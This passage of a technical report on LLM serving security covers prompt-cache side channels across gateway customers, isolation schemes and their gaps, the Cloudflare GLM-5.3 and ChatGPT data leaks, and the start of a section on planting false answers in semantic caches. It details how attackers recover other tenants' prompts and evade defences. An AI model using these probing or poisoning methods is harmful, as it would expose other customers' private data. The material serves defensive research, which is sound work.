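The label must reach the provider intact, however, and gateways can forward requests to other gateways that may replace it. Sun and colleagues chained two gateways, with the outer one giving each customer a different namespace. The two customers shared a cache again when the inner gateway replaced those labels with its own, but not when it passed them through. This evidence is limited because they ran each arrangement only once against a real provider. A replay with five new prompts against a simulated provider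 did confirm that the gateways forwarded the labels as expected each time.

The same loss can occur within a single product. Sub2API's connector for Grok models derived a separate namespace for each customer, while its general OpenAI connector passed on whatever the caller supplied, so two customers could share a namespace. Knowing which gateway a supplier uses therefore isn't enough to tell whether its customers are kept separate.

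The best evidence of the problem's scale is Sun and colleagues' survey of 28 closed models that were among the most used on OpenRouter between 26 July and 1 August 2026. They found at least one leaking route for 12 models and no leak for one. Tests of 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the surveyed models and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These shares include all traffic to the 12 models, and many of those requests may have travelled by other routes or with the customer's own credential. The survey also used only one pair of accounts.

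### The provider reports the hit

Network noise hardly matters here because the provider returns the number of cached tokens with the reply. A gateway that passes this count on to its customers gives an attacker a much clearer signal than response times do. Timing would have failed here, since Sun and colleagues found across 380 earlier observations that response times separated cache hits from misses little better than chance.

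Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens. A short question to a coding assistant can still be cached, because the assistant puts long public instructions in front of it. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of these instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each had a reproducible opening of at least 1,559 tokens. An attacker can copy that opening, and the private part of the prompt begins after it.

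How much of the private part an attacker can then recover depends on how finely the provider counts. On one commercial gateway serving a Grok model, the count rose by one for each correct token. Sun and colleagues used this to recover eight words planted by a second account of their own, in order and without a mistake. The attack needed 128 requests, or 258 with the control runs. But each word came from a list of four, so the secret held only 16 bits. In each of two runs with eight candidates per word, one request missed the cache for the shared beginning, and the method stopped rather than guess. They estimate that recovering eight words from a 2,048-word list would take 98,370 requests, including controls. They found no stable way to extract arbitrary text from a commercial service.

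OpenAI's current design makes word-by-word recovery harder. According to OpenAI, models from GPT-5.6 onwards match stored prefixes only at certain boundaries, such as the end of a message, so an attacker must guess everything up to the next boundary at once, as with vLLM's blocks. Older OpenAI models round the number of cached tokens down to a multiple of 128.

On OpenAI's newer models, a cache entry qualifies for the cheaper rate for at least 30 minutes, and each read extends that period. The reported count covers tokens billed at that rate, but OpenAI does not guarantee that such a request is any faster. A cache hit can therefore show up in the count even when response times give no sign of it. Through a gateway that pools its customers, someone would have half an hour or more to confirm a guess that a known document is in the cache.

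### What providers say about who shares a cache

The documented boundaries differ, even for the same model sold through different companies.

| Service | Requests can share a cache within | Source of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | one organisation and processing region | OpenAI |
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | one workspace | Anthropic's documentation, as reported by Sun and colleagues |
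| Claude on Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | one organisation | Anthropic's documentation, as reported by Sun and colleagues |
| Claude on Google Cloud | one project, or one organisation | Google Cloud gives the project; Anthropic's documentation, as reported by Sun and colleagues, the organisation |
| Google's Gemini | one project | Google's documentation, as reported by Sun and colleagues |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | one subscription | Microsoft |

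A workspace is a subdivision of a customer's Anthropic account, so a company that gives each department its own workspace also gives it a separate cache. It would lose that separation on Bedrock. This may be because, for Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic places the cache in the cloud company's infrastructure rather than its own.

The two descriptions of Claude on Google Cloud conflict, and the difference matters to a company that keeps clients in separate projects. Google Cloud's statement accompanies a list of older Claude models, ending with the 4.5 generation, so it may describe an earlier arrangement. Until the companies agree, it would be safer to assume that caches are shared within the wider of the two boundaries.

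All of these boundaries separate a provider's direct customers, but they separate a gateway's customers only if the gateway gives each one its own domain, and the provider may not allow enough domains for that. Sun and colleagues note that an Anthropic organisation can have at most 100 workspaces, and that OpenAI creates additional organisations for a customer only on request. A gateway with 1,000 customers and one Anthropic organisation must therefore put some of them in the same workspace.

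In August 2026, Sun and colleagues read OpenAI's documentation as describing the `prompt_cache_key` field only as a way to influence routing. OpenAI now states that separate keys keep cache reuse apart between groups of requests, and recommends one key per customer to help prevent people from probing for cache hits. Earlier measurements are consistent with this. When the NewAPI gateway derived a key for each customer, none of three attempts to reach another customer's cache succeeded on OpenAI's real service. All three succeeded when one customer could choose a key that matched another's, so the gateway has to set the key itself.

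### Checking a promise from outside

A provider's documentation covers all requests, including future ones, but customers have to trust that it is accurate. A test gives direct evidence, but only about one model on one route on the days it ran. Where both exist, they mostly agree. For example, OpenAI documents isolation between organisations, and *CacheProbe* found no cache sharing between separate accounts on OpenAI's direct interface. However, that test used GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its caching.

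"No sharing detected" is also weaker evidence of isolation than it sounds. In the direct test of Groq, the attacker's probes took 0.29 seconds on average, while prompts that should miss took 0.43. The test put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at 0.8%, which most fields would call significant but is far above $10^{-8}$. Groq's replies reported no cached tokens, so isolation is more likely. In the test with a single Groq account, real hits were slower on average than misses. Timing alone could have misled someone in either test.

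Sun and colleagues recently tested a provider, again unnamed, directly rather than through a gateway. When two teams at this provider used the same conversation identifier, they saw 832 more cached tokens than the usual background of 128. They did not try different identifiers, so they report an association and not a cause, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

Customers with two accounts can run a basic check for a shared cache. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026), published in April, provides a tool for this and instructions for testing a managed provider. The published measurements come only from the blogger's laptop and a rented GPU. On the GPU, running vLLM with no cache salt, the one correct guess out of five returned in 76 milliseconds and the others in 133 to 136. This test used a small model under light load, so it shows that the tool can detect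 a shared cache, but not whether any commercial service shares one between customers.

The post's practical advice applies more broadly than its numbers. All guesses should have the same length, because a short prompt that misses the cache can return sooner than a long one that hits. The tester can try each guess only once per account, because a repeat would match the cached copy of the first try. If every guess comes back slow, the tester still has to confirm that the other account's prompt was cached at the time.

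## How can caches be separated, and what does it cost?

Giving each tenant a separate cache stops one tenant from detecting another's entries through response times or the order of replies, but the server must then process and store shared text separately for each tenant. The extra computation and storage can be negligible or very large, depending on how much text the tenants have in common and how busy the server is. Several newer schemes keep some sharing, but each leaves an attacker at least one way to learn something.

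### A separate cache for every tenant

In vLLM, the cache salt provides this separation. With the salt written as $\sigma$, the two fingerprints are now

$$h_0 = H(\sigma,\ \text{tokens 1–16}), \qquad h_1 = H(h_0,\ \text{tokens 17–32}).$$

Because the fingerprints are chained, changing the salt changes them all. If the furniture retailer and the electronics shop have different salts, their identical system prompts get different fingerprints, and the server stores two copies. Even if the electronics shop correctly guesses the retailer's whole question, its request misses the cache. The retailer's repeat requests still hit because they use the same salt.

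This relies on the hash function never giving two different inputs the same fingerprint. vLLM has used SHA-256 by default since version 0.11, which makes such collisions practically impossible. It also offers a faster, non-cryptographic hash, but its documentation warns that collisions with this hash could leak private information between tenants.

SGLang can give each tenant a separate root in its radix tree, so a search from the electronics shop's root never reaches the retailer's branches. This also stops the order of replies from leaking information, because the scheduler finds only the sender's own prefixes. When Yan and Zhang tried both salts and separate trees on SGLang, the order attack never succeeded and the timing attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases, about the rate of random guessing.

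Salts work only in caches that require exact matches. As Addagada points out, a salt cannot make two embeddings less similar, so a semantic cache needs a separate index for each tenant.

The server has to choose the salt, based on the identity it has authenticated. In vLLM, the salt is an optional field in the request. If clients could fill in that field and the retailer's salt were "furniture-retailer", the electronics shop could enter the same value and go back to guessing. A client could protect itself with a long, random, secret salt, but an operator cannot rely on every customer to do that.

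Addagada's design, KVGov, computes the salt from the tenant's identifier and a secret that only the server holds. This adds 1.3 microseconds to a cache lookup. The server must discard any salt that the client sends, and it needs the customer's identity, which a gateway may have replaced with its own.

The operator must also decide who counts as a tenant. If everyone in a company shares one salt, colleagues can reuse each other's cache entries, but they can also probe for each other's prompts. Giving each employee a separate salt prevents both.

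### What separation costs

A hypothetical service has 100 tenants that all use the same 2,000-token system prompt. Each tenant sends ten requests while the cache entries last. The model is OPT-13B, which needs about 800 KB of cache and, on an A100 at full speed, 0.083 ms of computation per token. The table covers only the system prompt.

| | Full sharing | One cache per tenant | No cache between requests |
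|---|---|---|---|
| Times the server computes the prompt | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed in prefill | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| GPU time | 0.17 s | 17 s | 167 s |
| Memory | 1.6 GB | 160 GB | 1.6 GB per request in progress |

Separate caches save 90% of the computation here, compared with 99.9% for full sharing. If each tenant sends $r$ requests before its entry expires, separate caches keep about $1 - 1/r$ of the savings from full sharing, so they save nothing when each tenant sends only one request.

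Memory is the bigger problem in this example. The 100 copies need twice the memory of an 80 GB A100, before counting the model, so the server would have to evict some copies and recompute them later. Newer models store much less per token, but separate caches would still need 100 times as much memory for the system prompt as a shared one.

The delay added by separate caches depends heavily on load. Yan and Zhang tested an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 tenants using the same prefix. At 8 requests a second, the time to first token was 88 ms with separate caches and 86 ms with a shared one. At 16 requests a second, it was 1,858 ms with separate caches and 542 ms with a shared one, because the repeated prefill saturated the GPU and requests had to queue. vLLM's documentation says that salting protects users without compromising performance, but that is true only among requests that carry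 the same salt.

How much reuse is lost by separating users' caches also depends on whether users repeat their own text or each other's. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured potential reuse in public collections of prompts. In one set of long chats, potential reuse was 31% from a user's own earlier text and 9% from other users' text, so separate caches would keep most of it. In a set of one-off tasks, the figures were 0% and 63%, so separate caches would keep none.

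### Sharing only the common opening

KVGov has a second mode that leaves a common opening, such as a system prompt, unsalted and adds the salt where the prompts diverge. With a 16-token system prompt followed by a private question, the fingerprints become

$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens 1–16}), \qquad h_1 = H(\sigma,\ h_0,\ \text{tokens 17–32}).$$

Both shops can now reuse the system prompt, while everything from the question onwards stays separate. For a prompt of 2,119 tokens, Addagada estimates that this keeps 92.8% of the time saved by full sharing if the first 2,000 tokens are common, and 62.6% if the first 1,500 are. Addagada extrapolated these figures from response times on an undefended server. They may be slightly low, since the 1,500-token figure would be 71% if the time saved were proportional to the number of shared tokens.

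Attackers can still probe the common opening. Addagada argues that salting it would gain nothing, because text that every tenant sends cannot identify any of them. However, the same paper describes recovering system prompts as theft, since they often contain a company's policies and tool definitions. An attacker who can send raw text to the server could reconstruct an unsalted system prompt.

Someone also has to decide where the private text begins. Addagada suggests scanning for the first block that contains personal information, or following a policy on what tenants may share. If the scan misses a name, that name stays in the shared part.

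vLLM can't yet place the salt partway through a prompt. dr75 (2025), the developer who contributed the feature, implemented a single salt at the start. Several salts in one prompt would let colleagues share a document while protecting their questions from each other, but the server would have to keep track of where each salt belongs as it turns messages into tokens.

Operators already commonly use a simpler version, according to Chu and colleagues, sharing the cache for a fixed system prompt and separating everything after it. In Chu and colleagues' test with a system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, this did slightly better than their more elaborate scheme.

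### Sharing only what seems harmless

That scheme, SafeKV, tries to decide which text is safe to share:

1. The server marks every new block as private and records which tenant created it. Only that tenant can reuse it.
2. In the background, fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers, which takes about 0.1 ms.
3. A language model with one billion parameters looks for private information that the rules missed. This takes about 115 to 125 ms.
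4. If the small model is unsure, the service's main model checks the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.
5. If the checks find nothing private, the server makes the block available to all tenants.
6. The server then monitors how tenants use the block and makes it private again if the pattern looks like probing.

Because blocks start out private, slow checks delay sharing but expose nothing. The danger is a secret that the checks mistake for harmless text. Chu and colleagues write the probability of this as

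$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1 \times \alpha_2 \times \alpha_3,$$

where each $\alpha$ is the chance that one check misses a secret that the earlier checks also missed. Three checks with independent 10% miss rates would let through one secret in a thousand. But the main model sees only the cases that the small model was unsure about, so if the small model is confidently wrong, $\alpha_3$ is effectively 1.

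Such mistakes are more likely when a detail is sensitive only in combination with the rest of the prompt. On longer prompts of this kind, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the main model, stayed above 90%, but it can help only if the small model passes the case to it.

The monitoring in step 6 is meant to limit the damage. It divides the number of different tenants that used a block by the total number of hits. The ratio is 0.01 if one account makes all 100 hits, and 1 if 100 accounts hit the block once each. Chu and colleagues give two opposite rules. The first makes a block private when the ratio rises sharply after a history of use by a single tenant, and the second does so when the ratio stays low. An attacker could avoid the first rule by using only one account, and the second by spreading requests over many.

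The experiment seems to use the low-ratio rule. The attacker could no longer tell cache hits from misses once the rule took effect, but the signal was fully visible until then, so an attacker who needed only one answer would have it by then.

### Isolating a prefix after tenants share it

CacheSolidarity ignores what the text contains and watches who reuses it. Pennas and Guarnieri (2026), in *PrefixWall*, describe the same system under a different name. It works as follows:

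1. When a request adds an entry to the cache, the server records the sender as its owner.
2. When a different tenant's request matches existing entries, the server allows the reuse and flags the last entry that matched.
3. When a later request reaches a flagged entry, the server checks who owns the next one. The owner can continue to reuse it. For anyone else, reuse stops and the server computes the rest.

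Suppose the retailer asks about order 1001 and the electronics shop sends the same template with order 2002. The server flags where the shared part of the two prompts ends. If a third shop guesses "1001", it gets a cache miss even though the guess is right, because the entry after the flag belongs to the retailer. All three shops can still reuse everything before the flag.

The flag comes too late to stop a correct first guess. If the electronics shop had tried 1001 first, it would have hit the retailer's entry. Pennas and Guarnieri simulated such attacks on four public collections and could recover the secret on the first try in 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts. If the secret is in the first block, as it was in 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts, there is also no earlier entry to flag.

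Those averages come from attackers who had to guess. An attacker who wants to confirm a particular account number needs only one request, and CacheSolidarity stops them only if an earlier request has already triggered the flag. On a busy service with a common system prompt, ordinary traffic would soon trigger it. But the flag would also prevent tenants from sharing cache entries for a popular document placed after that prompt.

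Extra accounts don't help the attacker much, because a flag applies to everyone except the owner of the next entry. Ten accounts probing the same place get only one guess in total before the flag applies.

CacheSolidarity can also switch its isolation off when cache hits and misses take similar times, for example under heavy load. The administrator sets how similar they must be. In a ten-minute test, attacks stopped succeeding when the system kept isolation on until the distributions of hit and miss times overlapped by about 60% or more. The switch depends only on response times, so a service that reports cached tokens would still reveal hits while isolation was off. Its operator should therefore keep isolation on.

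### How the schemes performed

| | SafeKV | CacheSolidarity | KVGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Prompts with personal details, long chats, and requests with a common system prompt | 1,000 requests from 10 users, based on real chats with private details varied | 1,000 simulated attacks, plus response times from an A100 |
| Baseline | One cache per user | One cache per user | No defence |
| Remaining leakage | Attacker could tell hits from misses in under 6% of test periods on average | 3.9% of prompts unprotected | None in simulation |
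| Performance against baseline | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput | Up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency | Not measured |
| Overhead | First token 12% to 34% later than with full sharing, in long chats on two large models | 0.007 ms per request and 32 bytes per cache entry | 1.3 microseconds per lookup |

The leakage figures in the table measure different things, but Pennas and Guarnieri compared CacheSolidarity and SafeKV on the same prompts. CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of the prompts and SafeKV protected 97.0%. SafeKV failed on indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which CacheSolidarity protected because it doesn't depend on a prompt's meaning.

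Their performance comparison is less fair to SafeKV. SafeKV's code was not public, so they wrote their own version. In most tests, they ran its checking model on the same GPU as the main model. Its checks took 2.6 seconds on average, and other tenants could not reuse the text during that time. When the checking model had its own GPU, SafeKV's performance was much closer to CacheSolidarity's.

CacheSolidarity's gains of 70% and 30% are best cases. The gains were largest where users repeated each other's text but not their own, because separate caches then have nothing to reuse. CacheSolidarity did no better than separate caches where users repeated only their own text. On average, it came within 5% to 10% of full sharing.

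KVGov's result of zero follows from how the simulation works, as Addagada acknowledges, because no simulated probe can hit if different tenants' keys never match. The simulation is more informative about a weaker defence, emptying the cache at the end of each session. With that defence, two of the simulated attacks still succeeded in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials, because the attacker could probe while the victim's session was active.

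For operators who need complete protection, Pennas and Guarnieri themselves recommend separate caches.

### Noise and delays

An operator can also leave the cache shared and try to hide the difference in response times. Random noise is the simplest way, but an attacker can average it out. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, the average of $n$ independent measurements has a standard deviation of only

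$$\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Adding noise to response times slows a timing attack but does not remove the signal. Suppose a cache hit saves 10 ms and the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. An attacker learns little from one measurement, but averaging 100 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 2 ms, which makes the 10 ms difference easy to detect.

Song and colleagues already relied on repetition to overcome natural variation in their attack. Yan and Zhang tested how much repetition helped on their smallest model, where the basic timing attack rarely worked. They trained a classifier to rank guesses by how likely they were to be hits. It ranked a random hit above a random miss 81% of the time with ten measurements per guess and 96% with twenty, compared with 50% by chance.

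The server has to hold back each cache hit until a miss would have finished, because adding the same delay to every reply would leave the gap between hits and misses unchanged. Some misses take longer than others, so the target has to be near the slow end of their range. On an 8-billion-parameter model, delaying every sensitive request this way raised the typical time to first token from 149 to 417 ms. The GPU still avoids the repeated computation, so the service keeps its throughput, but users lose the faster replies.

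Shorter delays leak more information. Yan and Zhang first drew the target time at random from recent miss times, which added 10 ms on average. The classifier still ranked hits above misses 67% of the time, because the attacker's wrong guesses needed a full prefill and took longer than a typical miss. Holding replies until at least the 97th percentile of miss times added 35 ms and reduced the classifier's success rate to 53%. The server must also delay every later token by the same amount, because if it holds back only the first, the tokens produced in the meantime arrive in a burst and reveal the delay.

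Their own defence, Mirage, applies these delays only when someone appears to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations an account tries after the same sensitive prefix. The first continuation gets a normal reply, but a second soon afterwards triggers the delays. Mirage also shuffles the order of replies to simultaneous probes. An ordinary visitor waited 150 ms and an attacker 418 ms. Each of the three attacks tested succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases. Near full load, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches.

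The free first guess is again enough to confirm a single value. An operator can remove it, but then Mirage delays every sensitive request. An attacker can also weaken Mirage by using several accounts, because it keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so every new account brings another free guess. A single count for all users would close this gap, but it would also delay honest users. When Yan and Zhang tested that setting with many legitimate users of one prefix, Mirage delayed 93% of those users' requests, from 25 to 87 ms.

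A patient attacker could instead wait for the count to fall between guesses. In a test where the count reset before every guess and the victim's entry never expired, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang consider this scenario unrealistic, because the wait takes minutes and a busy server would normally evict the entry first. Their judgement is less certain where operators keep old entries for hours.

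## How do customers' data end up in each other's answers by accident?

Accidental leaks usually happen when a server reuses memory or a network connection that still holds another customer's data, or is still receiving it. A customer then sends an ordinary request and gets an answer containing someone else's text, without having to guess a prompt or time a reply. Cloudflare had such a leak in August and September 2026.

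### The leak at Cloudflare

On 27 August 2026, Cloudflare added GLM-5.3 to Workers AI, its service for running open models. Cloudflare describes GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, as a coding model for long tasks that involve many tools. Prompts for such tasks can become very long. Cloudflare set the model's limit at 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on its prefill servers had room for only 681,280.

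Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains that this mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang. Two accounts of that report describe what went wrong: Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, and Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026). For a prompt of 700,000 tokens, the sequence would be:

1. The decode server reserves enough blocks for the KV cache of the whole prompt.
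2. SGLang finds that the prompt is too long for the prefill server. It marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
3. A later check looks at whether the request has finished, but not at whether SGLang rejected it, so the request continues.
4. The prefill server processes the placeholder and fills one block.
5. The decode server reads all the reserved blocks. Except for that one, they still contain whatever earlier requests left there.
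6. The customer receives a fluent answer and the status code for success.

With 16-token blocks (Cloudflare may have used a different size), this prompt would need 43,750 blocks, and 43,749 of them would hold old data. The model computed attention over that old data as if it were the customer's prompt, so its answer could include text that other customers had recently sent to the same model.

The leak affected 155 responses, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. The number of people whose text leaked could be higher or lower than 155, because the system could use blocks left by several customers in one response or reuse one customer's blocks in several.

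Anyone with an account could have caused the leak by sending a long enough prompt, but they could not have chosen whose data came back. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone caused it deliberately. Cornelißen adds that the affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts.

### Why the tests missed it

Cloudflare knew before launch that the prefill servers had too little room for the longest prompts the model allowed. It expected SGLang to return an error for any prompt that did not fit. Its tests would not have shown that this was wrong, because they did not check whether the answers were right. Cornelißen says they checked status codes and speed, while Digital Matters says they checked status codes and streaming output. A leaking response would have passed all of these checks. Putting a made-up fact in a 700,000-token prompt and asking the model about it would have exposed the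 problem, because the model could not have answered.

Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as a fault that made the decode server produce garbage. On a server with a shared cache, garbage may be another customer's data, so a report of unexplained garbage deserves a security review.

The mismatch may have come from an optimisation. Cloudflare ran the previous version, GLM-5.2, with 8-bit weights on the prefill servers and 4-bit weights on the decode servers, because each format was faster for that stage. The 8-bit weights took up about 88 GB on each GPU and the 4-bit weights about 52 GB. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so if Cloudflare served it the same way, the prefill servers had much less memory left for the KV cache than the decode servers.

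### The response and the disclosure

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 with too little prefill memory |
| 8 September, late | Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reports the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme |
| 9 September | Cloudflare declares an incident and reproduces the leak within 25 minutes |
| 9 September, 14:00 | Cloudflare withdraws the model from public use |
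| 9 September, 19:40 | Cloudflare makes the model public again with a corrected configuration and a patched SGLang |
| 19 October | SGLang's developers release version 0.5.22, which Cloudflare recommends as the minimum |
| 26 October | Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts |

The prefill servers now have room for about 2.04 million tokens, three times as many as before and nearly twice the model's limit. Before any data moves between machines, the patched SGLang rejects prompts that are too long. Cloudflare also compares the size of the KV cache with the model's limit before each deployment. Either the patch or the deployment check alone would have prevented this leak.

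The technical response took less than a day, but customers waited almost seven weeks for an explanation. On the day of the fix, Cloudflare listed the incident on its status page as "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors" and did not mention exposed data. One reason to wait is that other companies were running the same SGLang code, and a full account would have shown attackers how to make those servers leak. Cloudflare could still have told the customers involved privately. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both note that Cloudflare did not say in its report whether it had.

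Finding those customers may not have been easy. Cloudflare could use prompt length to identify who had received the 155 responses, but to find out whose text was in them, it would have needed the responses themselves or a record of which requests had previously used each block.

### Leftover data in memory

The leak also required that the server leave a finished request's blocks unerased, which is normal in serving software. The next request writes over the old contents. Skipping the erasure saves time and is safe as long as every request fills a block before reading it.

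An earlier flaw, LeftoverLocals, also exposed language model output through leftover GPU memory. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024 in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 MB per question put to a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct its answer closely. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, whereas at Cloudflare the serving software itself read the old data and sent the result to a customer.

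Erasing each block before reuse would have kept other customers' text out of the 155 responses. In theory, this would add little delay. OPT-13B stores 1.6 GB for 2,048 tokens, which an A100 that can write 2 TB a second could overwrite in about 0.8 ms, compared with about 170 ms for prefill of the same tokens at full speed. Erasing would add more delay on a busy server, because it competes with decode for memory bandwidth.

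The answers would still have been wrong. In the attention formula, a key made of zeros gives a score of $s_{ij} = 0$. Before scaling, its weight is therefore

$$e^{s_{ij}} = e^{0} = 1,$$

and not 0. Tens of thousands of empty blocks would have taken up much of the model's attention, and the customer's real prompt was missing anyway. Erasing would have prevented the confidentiality failure but not the integrity failure.

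### Writes that arrive too late

While fixing the first bug, the SGLang team described related faults in how the prefill server sends its results to the decode server. Chen and colleagues explain that these transfers are fast because they bypass the processor. The sender writes directly to a memory address on the other machine. If that address has been reassigned by the time the data arrives, the data goes to the wrong request.

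Suppose the furniture retailer's request is waiting for its KV cache to arrive in block 3:

1. The prefill server starts writing the retailer's data to block 3 on the decode server.
2. The retailer's employee closes the window, which cancels the request.
3. The decode server frees block 3 and gives it to the electronics shop.
4. The electronics shop's own data arrives in block 3.
5. The last part of the retailer's transfer arrives and overwrites some of it.

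The electronics shop's answer now depends partly on the retailer's text. The SGLang team calls this a "distributed use-after-free", after the programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Here, one machine frees the memory and another keeps writing to it. To prevent this, the decode server has to keep the block reserved until it has confirmed that no more data is on the way.

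This fault is harder to find by testing than the one behind the Cloudflare leak. Any long enough prompt could trigger the Cloudflare bug, whereas a late write happens only if a request is cancelled at the wrong moment and the same block is quickly reused. Cornelißen reports that the fault affected default configurations from SGLang's 0.4 series, released in early 2025, but describes no leak resulting from it. Still, Cloudflare says that even a one-in-a-billion bookkeeping mistake would show up regularly at its volume of requests.

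Servers that run prefill and decode on the same machine, without these transfers, are not affected. For servers that do use them, SGLang 0.5.21 protects installations whose transfer software is Mooncake or NIXL by default, and those with MORI need 0.5.22. Some further corrections arrive only with 0.5.23, and the developers are not adding the fixes to older series. Operators who cannot yet upgrade from 0.5.19 or 0.5.20 can set certain environment variables as a stopgap.

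A cancelled request also caused the best-known leak in ChatGPT, on 20 March 2023. OpenAI kept user data in a Redis cache, which its servers reached through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Most such mix-ups caused an error, but sometimes the leftover reply was of the type that the next request expected.

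Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI also found that payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period might have been visible to others, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. The model was not involved in the leak. As part of the fix, OpenAI added a check that data returned from the cache belonged to the user who requested it.

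### What checksums and ownership checks can catch

A record in a user database normally contains the user's identity, so software can check that it matches the person making the request. A KV cache block contains only keys and values, which are numbers that don't identify the customer. To make a similar check, a server has to store additional information about each block.

SGLang offers a *checksum*, a short number computed from the data that changes if the data change. When an operator turns it on, the decode server compares the checksum of the KV cache it received with the checksum of the cache the prefill server sent. Cornelißen reports that at the end of October 2026 this check was off by default because of the extra work, and did not yet cover every model architecture.

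Cloudflare built a different check, which it described on 3 August 2026. Each physical block gets a tag that changes whenever the server assigns the block to a new request. The server also records which blocks and tags each request expects to use. Before decode reads from the cache, the check compares each block's current tag with the recorded one. If they differ, the server stops the request instead of returning an answer based on the wrong block.

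Cloudflare measured the slowdown on a mid-sized model with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000. With between one and eight requests running at once, throughput fell by 0.4% to 0.8%, and response times at the slow end (the 95th percentile) rose by about as much. Eight simultaneous requests is a light load. Cloudflare runs a model with 64 elsewhere in the same post, so the slowdown on a full server could be different.

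The check would probably not have caught the GLM-5.3 leak, though this is an inference from Cloudflare's published description of the check, which predates the incident. The decode server had properly assigned all 43,750 blocks in the example to the customer's request, so their tags would have been current and matched the server's record. The blocks held no data from that request, but the tags could not have shown this, because a tag changes when a block is assigned and doesn't record whether anything has been written to the block since.

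A late write would probably get past the tags too. After the decode server reassigns block 3, the block has a new tag, and the electronics shop's request expects that tag. The retailer's data then changes the contents of the block but not the tag. By the same reasoning, the two checks would handle the three kinds of fault as follows:

| Fault | Block tags | Transfer checksum |
|---|---|---|
| The block table points to a block that now belongs to another request | Detected | Missed, because the transfer itself was correct |
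| The block belongs to the right request, but nobody has filled it | Missed | Detected only if the checksum covers every reserved block |
| A late write changes a block after its reassignment | Missed | Detected only if the write arrives before the comparison |

Block tags are therefore most useful against a wrong entry in the block table, whether from a bug or an attacker who redirects the table. Even then, a small gap remains because Cloudflare checks the tags in a separate step before the attention calculation, so an entry that changes between the check and the read could still get through. Combining the two steps would have created timing problems between groups of GPU threads.

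A simpler check would be enough to detect blocks that nobody has filled. The decode server could count the tokens that arrived and compare the total with the length of the prompt. In the example, it would have found one token instead of the expected 700,000.

It is also unclear whether GLM-5.3 ran with the tag check on. Cloudflare turns the check on separately for each deployment, and the default setting does nothing.

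### What changed in SGLang 1.0

SGLang 1.0, released on 4 December 2026, includes a change that addresses the kind of assumption Cloudflare made. Earlier versions sometimes adjusted or ignored a setting they could not support, and continued with a warning. According to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), the software now refuses to start or rejects the request in a number of these cases. The developers will treat any remaining silent change to an explicit setting as a bug.

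Version 1.0 fixes another fault that could mix customers' data. Local Model Watch's *SGLang v1.0.0公開* (2026) reports that speculative decoding could write into other requests' memory when a text came close to the maximum length. In speculative decoding, the server drafts several tokens ahead and the main model then checks them. The drafted tokens probably ran past the end of the space reserved for the request. As with GLM-5.3, the problem appeared only near a length limit, which ordinary tests rarely reach.

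LMSYS does not list the transfer checksum among the main changes, and Local Model Watch does not describe it among the security changes, so operators should assume they still have to turn it on themselves.

SGLang also still changes some settings silently. Park (2026), in *SGLang v1.0.0 공개*, counts five such changes in version 1.0, one of which reduces the memory available for the KV cache. When an operator uses an attention component called aiter with a context length above 8,192 tokens, SGLang multiplies the operator's chosen memory share, which covers both the model's weights and the KV cache, by 0.85. If the operator sets the share to 90% and the weights take up 50% of the GPU's memory, the cache should get 40%. Instead, SGLang lowers the share to 76.5%, which leaves 26.5% for the cache, about a third less than planned.

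An operator who calculated the cache size from the setting alone could therefore unknowingly recreate Cloudflare's mismatch. Cornelißen recommends reading the actual size from SGLang's startup log and lowering the maximum prompt length if a prompt of that length would not fit in the cache. Operators need to repeat this check after any change to the weights, their numerical precision or the way the model is split across GPUs.

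## Can an attacker plant a false answer in a semantic cache?

An attacker can plant a false answer if they share the cache with the victim. The attacker sends a prompt that resembles the victim's question but leads the model to give an answer the attacker has chosen. The cache stores that answer and returns it to the next person who asks something similar. This worked in most attempts in two studies from 2026, on systems the researchers set up themselves.

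### How the false answer reaches someone else

Suppose the shops' support assistant has a semantic cache that all tenants share, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. The cache compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

The attack then takes three steps:

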